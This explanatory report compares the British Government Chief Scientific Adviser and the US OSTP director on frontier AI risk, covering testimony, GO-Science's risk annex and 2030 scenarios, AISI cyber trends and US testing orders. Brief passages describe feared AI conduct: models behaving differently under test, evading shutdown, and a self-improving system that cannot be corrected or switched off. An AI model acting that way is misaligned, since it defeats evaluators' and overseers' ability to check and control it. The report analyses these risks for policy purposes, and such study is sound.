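# Government chief scientific advisers in Britain and the United States on frontier AI risk

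## What government science advisers do in Britain and the United States

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) in Britain and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in the United States are their governments' senior science advisers. In recent years both have had to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments worry that a model able to write software, explain laboratory methods and act on a user's behalf might also help someone cause mass deaths, or might escape its operators' control.

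Both posts are much older than the worry about frontier AI. Harold Wilson's Labour government created the British post in the mid-1960s and appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. Congress set up the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. The British adviser is an official who is somewhat separate from policymaking, while the American adviser is usually a member of the president's own team.

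### The British post

The prime minister picks the GCSA after an open competition. Rishi Sunak chose Angela McLean in February 2023. The press release, *New Government Chief Scientific Adviser Appointed* (2023), describes the job as giving independent scientific advice to the prime minister and cabinet and improving how government as a whole uses evidence. Most holders come from outside the civil service. McLean was a professor of mathematical biology at Oxford who modelled the spread of infections, though she had spent more than three years as chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. Her predecessor, Patrick Vallance, had run research and development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

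The GCSA reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service. No statute defines the role, as the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* explains, whereas the chief medical officer's role has a statutory basis. A GCSA therefore has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to make a minister take advice. But the adviser can raise a danger inside government before any minister has asked about it, because official guidance, *Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2025), makes the GCSA responsible for advice that is both "proactive and demand-led".

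Three months into the job, McLean had spent no time alone with the prime minister. She confirmed this when the MP Graham Stringer asked about it at her first hearing as adviser, transcribed in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The work of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser* (2023). She had attended Cabinet once, for an early discussion of AI, and Sunak had come to a meeting of the Council for Science and Technology, an independent advisory board that she co-chairs.

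The adviser's staff work in the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). They convene expert roundtables at short notice, write assessments of new technologies and study possible futures, according to the office's *About us*. They also support the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that advises ministers in a crisis and became famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. Outside emergencies, the adviser contributes to the National Risk Register, which the Institute for Government describes as a list of worst-case scenarios with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of striking Britain within five years. The register is one way a scientific judgement about AI could reach ordinary emergency planning.

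Individual departments also have their own chief scientific advisers, whom the GCSA does not manage. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025), McLean said that each of them answers to someone in their own department and has only a "dotted line" to her, although she helps to appoint them, meets them as a group every week and views them "as mine". GO-Science steps in when a problem matters to several departments at once, as AI does.

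Some of these departmental advisers have more direct power than the GCSA. At the same hearing, Tamsin Mather of the Ministry of Defence said that the ministry's adviser manages a core research budget of about £500 million. She also said that the adviser and an expert committee had stopped a military procurement, Morpheus, on technical grounds. McLean had less direct influence over money. She was holding boards to check that departments' bids for research funding fitted together and were based on evidence.

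### Advising and deciding

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Sir Patrick Vallance—Valedictory* (2023) reproduces the evidence Vallance gave MPs about the job a month after leaving it. He told them that a GCSA needs expertise only in applying "scientific principle and method" to whatever the problem is. The adviser brings together people who know the subject and presses them until they make clear what is known and what is uncertain. His example was the COP26 climate summit, where he served as chief scientist without being a climate scientist. John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, had called the role "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion".

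Vallance said that his knowledge of how companies develop drugs and vaccines had mattered during the pandemic, but he still thought that a government choosing a new GCSA should not look for a particular specialism. He wanted the post to change hands about every five years so that someone from outside would keep bringing a different perspective. Neither he nor McLean came to the job as an AI researcher. By his account, that does not disqualify them, since the adviser can consult people who are. His experience with vaccines suggests that a lack of AI expertise could matter more in an emergency, when there is less time to find the right people and decide which of them to believe.

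When Stringer asked whether SAGE should have had more economists, Vallance thought it would be a mistake for a single board to weigh the science and the economics together, because in a democracy ministers should make those trade-offs. Economists could advise ministers separately. By the same reasoning, a GCSA can tell ministers how likely specialists think a given misuse of AI is, how far they disagree and what evidence would resolve the disagreement, but ministers should decide whether to delay a model's release and accept slower growth.

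By 2023, McLean and Vallance had written a series of reviews of technology regulation, and ministers had accepted the recommendations submitted so far. McLean told MPs that year that carrying them out was no longer her job, "because I am an adviser".

In practice the separation is less clear, because a GCSA can be independent about the evidence while working towards a goal that a politician has chosen. At that hearing, McLean described her immediate task on AI as helping to deliver Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's objective of making Britain a leader in safe and effective AI. She said she would do this by giving independent advice and challenging the government's new AI taskforce.

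The public sees only part of the advice. Under the government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, independent scientific advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish their research, and should respect the government's right to consider factors other than science. Vallance believed that government should publish the science advice in its reports. He told MPs that publication needed permission, and that all the reports from his time had been published, although he and his colleagues had "to battle a bit" over some of them. He also had SAGE's minutes and papers published during the pandemic, whereas earlier practice had been to wait until an emergency ended. GCSAs also advise ministers in conversation, so a GCSA who has published nothing on an AI danger may still have discussed it with them.

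### The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy

The American post has a firmer legal basis than the British one and is much closer to politics. The president nominates the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and the Senate confirms the nominee. OSTP is part of the Executive Office of the President, which serves the president directly. Under a 1976 act, the director advises the president on science and technology and helps prepare the federal research budget. The act gives OSTP no power to license or regulate AI developers.

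The director's influence comes mostly from the president. OSTP staff help draft executive orders and national strategies, coordinate the science agencies, and work with the White House budget office to tell those agencies which research to favour. The office's size varies from one president to the next, and many of its staff are on loan from other parts of government.

The OSTP director usually also serves as assistant to the president for science and technology, a White House staff position that does not require Senate confirmation and makes the holder a political aide. But one person can run the office while another advises the president. When Eric Lander, Joe Biden's first OSTP director, resigned, Biden put the sociologist Alondra Nelson in charge of the office and made Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, his acting science adviser. Arati Prabhakar then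 took on both roles.

A presidential aide helps make policy and then defends it to Congress, reporters and other governments. The aide's private advice to the president normally stays confidential, and a president can claim executive privilege to protect it. OSTP publishes a good deal, but it does so as part of the administration. Scientists and executives from outside government advise through a separate body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which issues its own reports. The OSTP director usually co-chairs the council.

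### How to read what they say in public

If a GCSA tells MPs that specialists disagree about whether AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, that is evidence about the state of expert opinion, because the GCSA's job is to find out what experts think. It does not show what the GCSA would like ministers to do. If an OSTP director tells Congress that the same danger does not justify new rules, that is very good evidence of what the administration has decided, but weak evidence about the danger itself, since the director would have had to defend the decision in any case.

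The two posts also differ in tenure. McLean has served under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, prime ministers from two parties, while an OSTP director normally leaves with the president who chose him or her. If OSTP's position on AI shifts after an election, the election is therefore the most likely explanation, and the shift alone doesn't show that there were new scientific findings.

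The contrast between the two roles is easy to overstate. McLean told MPs in January 2025 that any GCSA would argue for strong spending on research and that she would not be doing her job otherwise, so a GCSA's enthusiasm for research funding should be given somewhat less weight. OSTP directors have often been accomplished scientists, and a technical remark from one of them can carry weight on its own. The most informative statements from either side are probably those that are hard to reconcile with government policy. McLean made one at the same hearing, when the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether there was robust evidence that innovation drives growth, which Starmer's government had put at the centre of its programme. McLean replied that academics had told her team that the link was "not that robust". A presidential aide would find it harder to say something similar about a central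 policy of the president's.

### The holders

| Post | Holder | Background | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSA | Patrick Vallance | Physician, former head of research at GlaxoSmithKline | April 2018 to April 2023 |
| GCSA | Angela McLean | Mathematical biologist | From April 2023 |
| OSTP director | Eric Lander | Geneticist | First director under President Biden |
| Acting heads | Alondra Nelson (office), Francis Collins (science adviser) | Sociologist; geneticist | Between Lander and Prabhakar |
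| OSTP director | Arati Prabhakar | Applied physicist, former head of the defence research agency DARPA | To the end of Biden's presidency in January 2025 |
| OSTP director | Michael Kratsios | Technology policy official and former AI company executive | Under President Trump, in the term that began in January 2025 |

Nothing Vallance has said since mid-2024 comes from an independent adviser. He was science minister from July 2024 until he resigned in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister* (2026). A week later, Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his next appointment.

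### Who tests the models

None of these people examine AI models themselves. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In the United States, CAISI, a Commerce Department centre renamed CAISSI during 2026, tests frontier models. When an adviser describes what a current model can do, the measurement usually comes from one of these bodies, the company that built the model or outside researchers.

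Until July 2026, GO-Science and AISI both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Burnham abolished DSIT that month, soon after becoming prime minister, and split its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). GO-Science, still headed by McLean, went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the third department to host it since the start of 2023.

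GO-Science describes the new arrangement as administrative only and itself as operationally independent, and the GCSA does not have to go through the host department to reach the prime minister. McLean may still have lost something in the move, because as GCSA she had belonged to the executive team of DSIT, the department responsible for AI policy, and that team no longer exists. The Cabinet committee on digital and technology matters is also gone, which leaves no Cabinet committee with a specific brief for science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The same article reported that the Commons was about to narrow the science committee's official remit to GO-Science alone, which would exclude the institute that tests the models.

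## How the advisers have judged the danger and the timing of advanced AI

Committees in both Houses of Parliament have asked Vallance and McLean how dangerous AI might become. In their answers, both advisers focused more on which harms deserve attention first and how little anyone could yet measure. Neither gave them a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI.

### Vallance in May 2023

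When the MP Katherine Fletcher asked Vallance whether the speed of AI had surprised him, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had surprised everyone. He said large generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were doing things that even people very close to the field had not been sure they would do.

His most immediate concern was that people would find it harder to tell what was real, and he thought labels on AI output might help. He was also concerned about jobs, where he thought the effect could be as large as that of the industrial revolution, when economic output fell at first while people moved into new kinds of work. He wanted the government to work out early which jobs were most exposed and how to retrain people. His last concern was that models would start to do things nobody expected. He called this a slightly longer-term question and said people disagreed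 about how far it could go. He didn't take a side, but he advised the MPs to find out which assumptions led people to different views.

Two months earlier, AI researchers and entrepreneurs had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Graham Stringer asked Vallance whether supporters of a pause were wrong, given that China would carry on. Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible to him.

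That is an argument against Britain pausing alone. It does not rule out a pause that China joined, and Vallance had said a few minutes earlier that countries needed an international position on AI because none could protect itself alone. By his own account, a British pause would also have had little effect on frontier AI, since he expected big companies to build the leading models, and even London-based DeepMind was American-owned.

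In October 2024 Lord Wei said that Vallance, by then science minister, had told peers the discussion of AI dwelt too much on safety and too little on opportunities, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). This account is second-hand, and the view it describes may reflect a change of emphasis more than a change of mind, because Vallance had already told MPs in 2023 that they shouldn't see AI as all risk.

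### McLean's missing description

McLean called herself "a real AI optimist" when she appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in July 2023. The chair, Greg Clark, then asked her about a warning from Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak, that the models expected within two years could be dangerous enough to kill many people. McLean neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. She said that people were anxious because the builders of the newest models were surprised by what the models could do, whereas an engineer normally knows exactly what a new product will and won't do.

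Clark pointed out that if Clifford was right, new rules were urgent. McLean answered that, regardless of Clifford's statement, AI capabilities had increased sharply and the government needed to be able to measure how safe these products were. The two years Clifford had given ended in mid-2025 without any AI-enabled mass killing, but his claim was about what models could make possible, which is harder to check.

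At the same hearing McLean said that entries in the National Risk Register should name the warning sign that would make officials reopen the file. In November 2023 Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked her whether Britain had such signs for AI. McLean's answer is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She said that Britain could not have them yet, because nobody had an "engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk". With its unstated steps filled in, her argument runs like this:

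1. A warning sign is something measurable that changes before the disaster happens.
2. To choose one, officials need to know which events lead to the disaster, and in what order.
3. Scientists know this for pandemics. McLean, who had spent her career modelling infections, said she could spell out in detail how the previous day's case of swine flu might become a pandemic. Roughly, the virus has to pass from person to person, each patient has to infect more than one other on average, and the outbreak has to outrun attempts to contain it. Health agencies can watch for each of these.
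4. Nobody had spelled out the equivalent events for an AI catastrophe.
5. So nobody could say what to watch for.

This argument doesn't show that the risk is small, because a route to disaster may exist even if nobody can describe it. McLean didn't claim otherwise. She told the peers that her advice had to include the views of people who thought "truly dreadful things might happen" as well as those who saw no pathway to them, and that opinion varied so widely partly because there was so little evidence. She added that the disagreement was not between companies and universities.

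McLean herself gave a good counterexample to step 2. Later in the hearing, she said that plenty of medicines work without anyone knowing why, and that there are other ways to make sure they are safe enough. By the same reasoning, officials could watch for trouble from AI without understanding how it would arise. But drug regulators can do this because a harmful drug usually injures a few patients before millions take it. With a catastrophe that happens only once, there are no early cases to learn from, so officials have little to go on except a description of the kind McLean wanted.

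She said supplying it was part of the job of the AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced that month. The institute would describe what might go wrong and find scientific ways to measure it, with properly designed experiments that other people could repeat. In most sciences, she said, it is shameful to publish a result nobody can reproduce, but AI research did not yet have that tradition. She also mentioned that work on what "bad actors" might do was continuing "behind wires", so some descriptions may exist in secret.

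Baroness Harding asked what it would mean to regulate AI like medicines. McLean said that people had argued vigorously to her that this was a bad model, but she followed the comparison through. Developers try a new drug in a test tube, then usually in animals, then in a very small number of people. AI had no equivalent of any of these stages, and the institute would have to invent them. Unlike a drug, an AI model might behave differently if it could tell that it was in a trial, and this weakness in the comparison matters for the worst risks.

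### An AI-assisted cyberattack, link by link

Cyberattacks are a good case for McLean's test, because much of the evidence she asked for has since arrived. In general terms, the route from a capable model to large-scale harm has six links:

1. A model has the separate skills that an attack needs, such as finding weaknesses in software.
2. It can combine them over a long task with little human help.
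3. People who want to do harm can get hold of it.
4. They use it to break into real systems that somebody is defending.
5. The damage spreads across many organisations faster than they can repair it.
6. Essential services stay down long enough for many people to die, or for society to suffer lasting damage.

AISI has measured the first link for years. In late 2023, models completed 9% of the tasks that it rates as apprentice-level. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed 50%. During 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of experience.

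For the second link, AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

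The lag between closed and open models is a partial measure of access to dangerous AI skills. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control, so the lag shows roughly how long only a few companies control such a skill. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

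From the fourth link on, the evidence depends more on judgement. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. At the start of December 2026 the agency went further, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. The last two links depend on how fast companies repair their systems and whether hospitals and power networks have working backups, which nobody can measure by testing a model.

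Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that models have the necessary skills and, if they do, a 1% chance that all the later links hold. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If models certainly have the skills, it rises to 1 in 100, and more progress on that first link alone can't push it higher. But a better model also helps attackers move faster than defenders, so the 1% would probably grow too. AISI's results are therefore good warning signs, of the sort McLean said did not exist in 2023, but they don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

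### What GO-Science found about existential risk and human-level AI

A month before her November hearing, McLean's office surveyed the wider debate in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), for which it consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The paper was an annex to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), the main paper for that autumn's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. McLean described the main paper to the Communications and Digital Committee as "a sort of call to arms" and her office's annex as "honest brokerage".

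GO-Science concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts thought one very unlikely. This is a weak finding, since almost nothing about a technology that doesn't exist yet can be ruled out. The office's account of what such a threat would require is more informative. A model would need some control over critical systems, such as weapons or finance, and the ability to defeat their safeguards.

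The experts had proposed three broad routes to this point. In one, a self-improving system pursues its goal in a way that harms people, and nobody can correct it or switch it off. In another, one company gets so far ahead that its model underlies many key systems, which then fail together. In the third, people gradually hand over critical systems until they depend on AI that they don't fully understand. These outlines are much less detailed than McLean's account of a pandemic would be. GO-Science acknowledged that there were no agreed measures for the riskiest characteristics, which included a model's ability to evade shutdown and to recognise when it is in training.

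The experts were just as divided about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Their estimates for its arrival ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). In earlier surveys, estimates of when human-level AI would have an even chance of having arrived ranged from 2040 to 2068.

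GO-Science gave no date of its own for AGI. It warned that many of those predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the models. It also doubted that AGI was a very useful concept, because a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. The cyber results support this view, since they matter whether or not the models count as AGI.

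### Five scenarios for 2030

GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 rather than a forecast. They vary in how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The full version, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), scores each of these factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
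|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers build highly autonomous agents. Accidents and attacks follow, and terrorists try to use the agents to make bioweapons. | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Big companies deploy narrow systems that replace workers in some industries. The public turns against AI. | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems come from many countries. Fraud, voice cloning and theft of trade secrets overwhelm the authorities. | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
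| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company launches a system that seems to be AGI. It passes the agreed checks, but evaluators suspect that it may behave differently under test. | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | Models still make factual mistakes and struggle with long tasks. Investors lose interest. | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science deliberately excluded largely benign futures from its scenarios. It also left out any new government action so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. The scenarios therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is.

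On the Friday before her November hearing, McLean's team tried the scenarios on a group of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments. In three groups, they discussed how their departments would cope in each scenario and what they could do beforehand to improve the outcome. Lord Hall asked McLean which scenario was the worst. She said her least favourite was the one in which AI disappoints and everyone goes back to spreadsheets and Google. When he said he had meant the most challenging, she chose "probably the AI Wild West", because the government would face an "anthill" of developers instead of four or five companies it could bring into line. One person in the discussion had been happy to leave this to the market, while another thought regulators would need to design AIs to regulate the AIs.

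McLean didn't have the scenarios with her and seems to have blended two of them. She described open models becoming the best ones, which is closer to the written "Unpredictable advanced AI" scenario than to the written "Wild West". Whichever she had in mind, she was worried about the problem that the number of developers would pose for government. She did not pick the scenario in which a single company's system might slip out of control.

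By late 2026, "AI disappoints" was clearly wrong about capability. In that scenario, models in 2030 still need close supervision and struggle with multi-step tasks, but AISI was already seeing that the length of tasks models complete alone was doubling every few months. In the workforce scenario, the leading laboratories turn to narrow systems, but frontier models are still general-purpose.

The other three scenarios were each partly right. The most capable models are closed ones from a few large companies, as in "Advanced AI on a knife edge", but open models are only months behind on cyber tasks, much closer than that scenario has them. GLM and DeepSeek are both Chinese, which fits the "Wild West", where authoritarian states release some of the most advanced models, although "moderately capable" now looks much too low. Open developers have not overtaken the big laboratories as they do in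 "Unpredictable advanced AI", but with so short a lag, a dangerous ability at the frontier could be freely available within the year. GO-Science had expected the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. None of them describes a world in which the best models are closed and nearly equal ones are free to download, and a government preparing for 2030 would now want one that does.

### McLean's later answers

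McLean's public position changed little over the next year or so. In October 2024 Lord Wei asked her whether people who cared about safety could intervene if catastrophic risks grew. She told the Science and Technology Committee that this would need new regulation, which ministers were discussing, and that the safety institute put Britain in a good position to decide what form it should take. She did not address how large the risk was. She also said again that scientific results used in government must be repeatable.

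In January 2025, the MP Martin Wrigley asked McLean how she prepared for shocks that nobody predicts, such as the sudden appearance of a Chinese AI system. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the networks that scan for new technologies and risks, and about preparations that would help in almost any emergency. For example, she keeps printed copies of her instructions for the first hour of a crisis at both her homes, in case communications fail. This kind of planning doesn't require a description of how the disaster comes about, so it partly fills the gap she had identified in 2023.

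Among AI-related harms, she has spoken most strongly about a nearer one, misinformation. In November 2023 she said she and her colleagues were "all extremely worried" about misinformation in the coming election, and she personally favoured a public information campaign. In January 2025 she named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest challenge to public trust in science.

She had also predicted in 2023 that evidence from the next generation of models would settle some of the disagreement about catastrophic risk. Her January 2025 hearing was almost a year before AISI published its first trends report, so none of these answers reflects the cyber results.

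## What the advisers did about rules and testing at home

Patrick Vallance's main contribution to Britain's AI rules appeared in March 2023, a month before he left the GCSA post. The chancellor had wanted advice on how to regulate new technologies so that companies could introduce them quickly and safely. *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023) covered the digital ones, from drones to generative AI. Two experts, Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford, worked on it with him. MPs put Clifford's warning to McLean that July.

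Vallance thought the government should regulate the applications of AI, not the advance of the technology. He wrote that the acceptable level of risk depends on the sector and the context, so existing regulators would do most of the regulating, but he thought they were badly set up for it. More than ten regulators dealt with digital technology, and their mandates overlapped and sometimes contradicted each other. They struggled to hire people who understood AI, and they had little to gain from approving something new.

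### The sandbox and the copyright code

Vallance's first recommendation was a regulatory sandbox for AI, shared by several regulators and running within six months. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product on real customers for a limited time, while regulators watch closely, relax certain rules and don't fine the firm. In Vallance's design, the regulators would end the test by giving the firm one joint decision, and would use what they had learned to improve the rules. He suggested starting with areas where the rules were unclear, such as generative AI and medical devices that use AI.

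HM Government (2023) accepted all his recommendations the same month. Progress on the sandbox was slow. By the time the review had produced three more reports, HM Treasury told Parliament only that the government had outlined four options for a sandbox and would give more detail later.

Even if the regulatory sandbox had been set up promptly, it would have done little about the dangers of frontier AI. A sandbox helps firms whose products already fall under a regulator's rules, and Britain had no rules on how much help a general-purpose model may give a hacker. The review did not propose testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment.

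Vallance's second recommendation was for ministers to announce a clear position on copyright and generative AI. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. Mishcon de Reya's *Pro-innovation regulation of digital technologies* (2023) recounts that the government proposed in 2022 to let anyone mine such material for commercial purposes, but then said it would reconsider. Vallance wanted developers to be able to mine publicly available work as input, while copyright would still apply to whatever the models produced.

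The government accepted this recommendation too, but promised something closer to paying for the material than to mining it freely. The Intellectual Property Office would write a code of practice by the summer, and a developer that signed up could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. Ministers said they might legislate if the two sides couldn't agree. The two sides did not agree, and the government gave up on the voluntary code in February 2024.

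Some of the other acceptances also committed the government to little. Vallance wanted a legal defence for security researchers who break into computers in the public interest, and the government replied that it was considering the merits and risks. He wanted clearer data protection guidance for companies that sell access to AI models, and the government agreed in principle but left the decision to the independent data regulator. The number of accepted recommendations is therefore a poor measure of a GCSA's influence.

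### Finding people who understand the technology

Vallance left regulators' funding and skills to a later report, which McLean led after succeeding him, according to the government's response (HM Government, 2023). That cross-cutting report, part of HM Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, looked at how to give regulators incentives to take risks for innovation without compromising public safety, and at the resources they need to deal with new technology.

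In May 2023, answering a question about science graduates in the civil service, Vallance told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government would never match private salaries and didn't need to. He said a sense of purpose and a decent career path could attract people, provided government hired them before a company did. That is optimistic for frontier AI, because developers want to hire the same people who can test the most capable models.

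### Vallance at the centre of government

As science minister from July 2024, Vallance could make decisions as well as give advice. But his last brief covered science, innovation, research and nuclear power. Kanishka Narayan was the minister for AI, so the government's AI decisions from that period were probably not mainly Vallance's.

Vallance took on AI on 24 July 2026, when Andy Burnham made him chair of a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth. Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, leads the taskforce, which also answers to the cabinet secretary. Vallance's statement on his appointment was about opportunities and did not mention risk. On the same day, the government also made him chair of the Oxford–Cambridge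 growth corridor.

The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance had helped to set up during the pandemic and which he named first when MPs asked what he was proudest of. The Vaccine Taskforce could push hard to get vaccines made because a separate regulator decided whether they were safe enough to use. The comparison is imperfect because AISI can test a model but cannot keep it off the market.

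AISI moved out of DSIT and into the same central office as the taskforce, but the announcement did not put it under Vallance. Being close to the prime minister could help the testers by letting them report worrying results more directly. It could also hurt them if a result was awkward for a nearby colleague whose job was to get AI adopted quickly.

Two months later, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, a specialist in these risks, would be the taskforce's security adviser and AISI's vice-chair. She had helped to build AISI and is better placed than Vallance to judge a technical warning. However, she took these roles as she stepped back, for personal reasons, from full-time roles as the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Burnham had not yet named a new AI adviser at the time of the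 announcement.

### From Biden's order to Kratsios's plan

The Biden administration, in which Arati Prabhakar was OSTP director, used both voluntary commitments and a legal requirement. Leading AI companies committed to share details of their models with a new testing centre in the Commerce Department and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to notify the government when they trained a very large model. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes the threshold as the computing power for roughly 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

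Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The duty to notify had lasted less than fifteen months. Agreements giving the government access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release, continued in revised form.

Trump then told three advisers, including Michael Kratsios, to write a plan for American dominance in AI and to remove Biden's policies. The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, and Kratsios presented it on 30 July at CSIS, a Washington think tank (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). The plan favoured fast development and few rules, but it also called for the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, a task that became more important a year later.

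In January 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". OSTP usually coordinates such work across the federal government, and PYMNTS reported that Kratsios said he and his team were doing so.

An order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, required Kratsios and David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser on AI, to draft a proposal for a federal standard that would displace state AI laws. The proposal needed approval from Congress because a president can't repeal state laws by order. The administration published a policy framework in March 2026, and a bipartisan draft bill in early June would have displaced some state laws temporarily. Meanwhile, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury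 (2026). States such as New York and California kept passing laws on frontier models.

By then Sacks had used up the 130 days he could serve as a special government employee. In March he moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he and Kratsios co-chair, according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*.

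### The turn towards testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit software weaknesses on its own. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The agreements departed less from the Action Plan, which had asked for such evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reported that the department had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the plan and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives.

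An executive order on testing nearly appeared on 21 May. Trump rejected the draft a few hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns, and signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The result was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary process that works roughly like this:

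1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
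5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences first.

Biden's threshold depended on the computing power used to train a model, which a developer knows in advance. The new one depends on what the model can do, which is closer to what matters but requires a test. It is also narrower, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological virus would not qualify.

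Kratsios had a small formal part in this. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency in the lead. As assistant to the president for science and technology, his second title, Kratsios is one of the officials they must consult on the tests and the voluntary framework, and the NSA's director must also consult him on the threshold. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly did much of the drafting, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach. Two weeks after the signing, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the officials running AI policy and did not include Kratsios.

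The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. By mid-October the administration had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In September Trump asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and police themselves. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they do.

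### Who the testing centre answers to

The Commerce Department's centre, now called CAISI, lost two directors within four months, just as its work became more important. The administration hired and fired one within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

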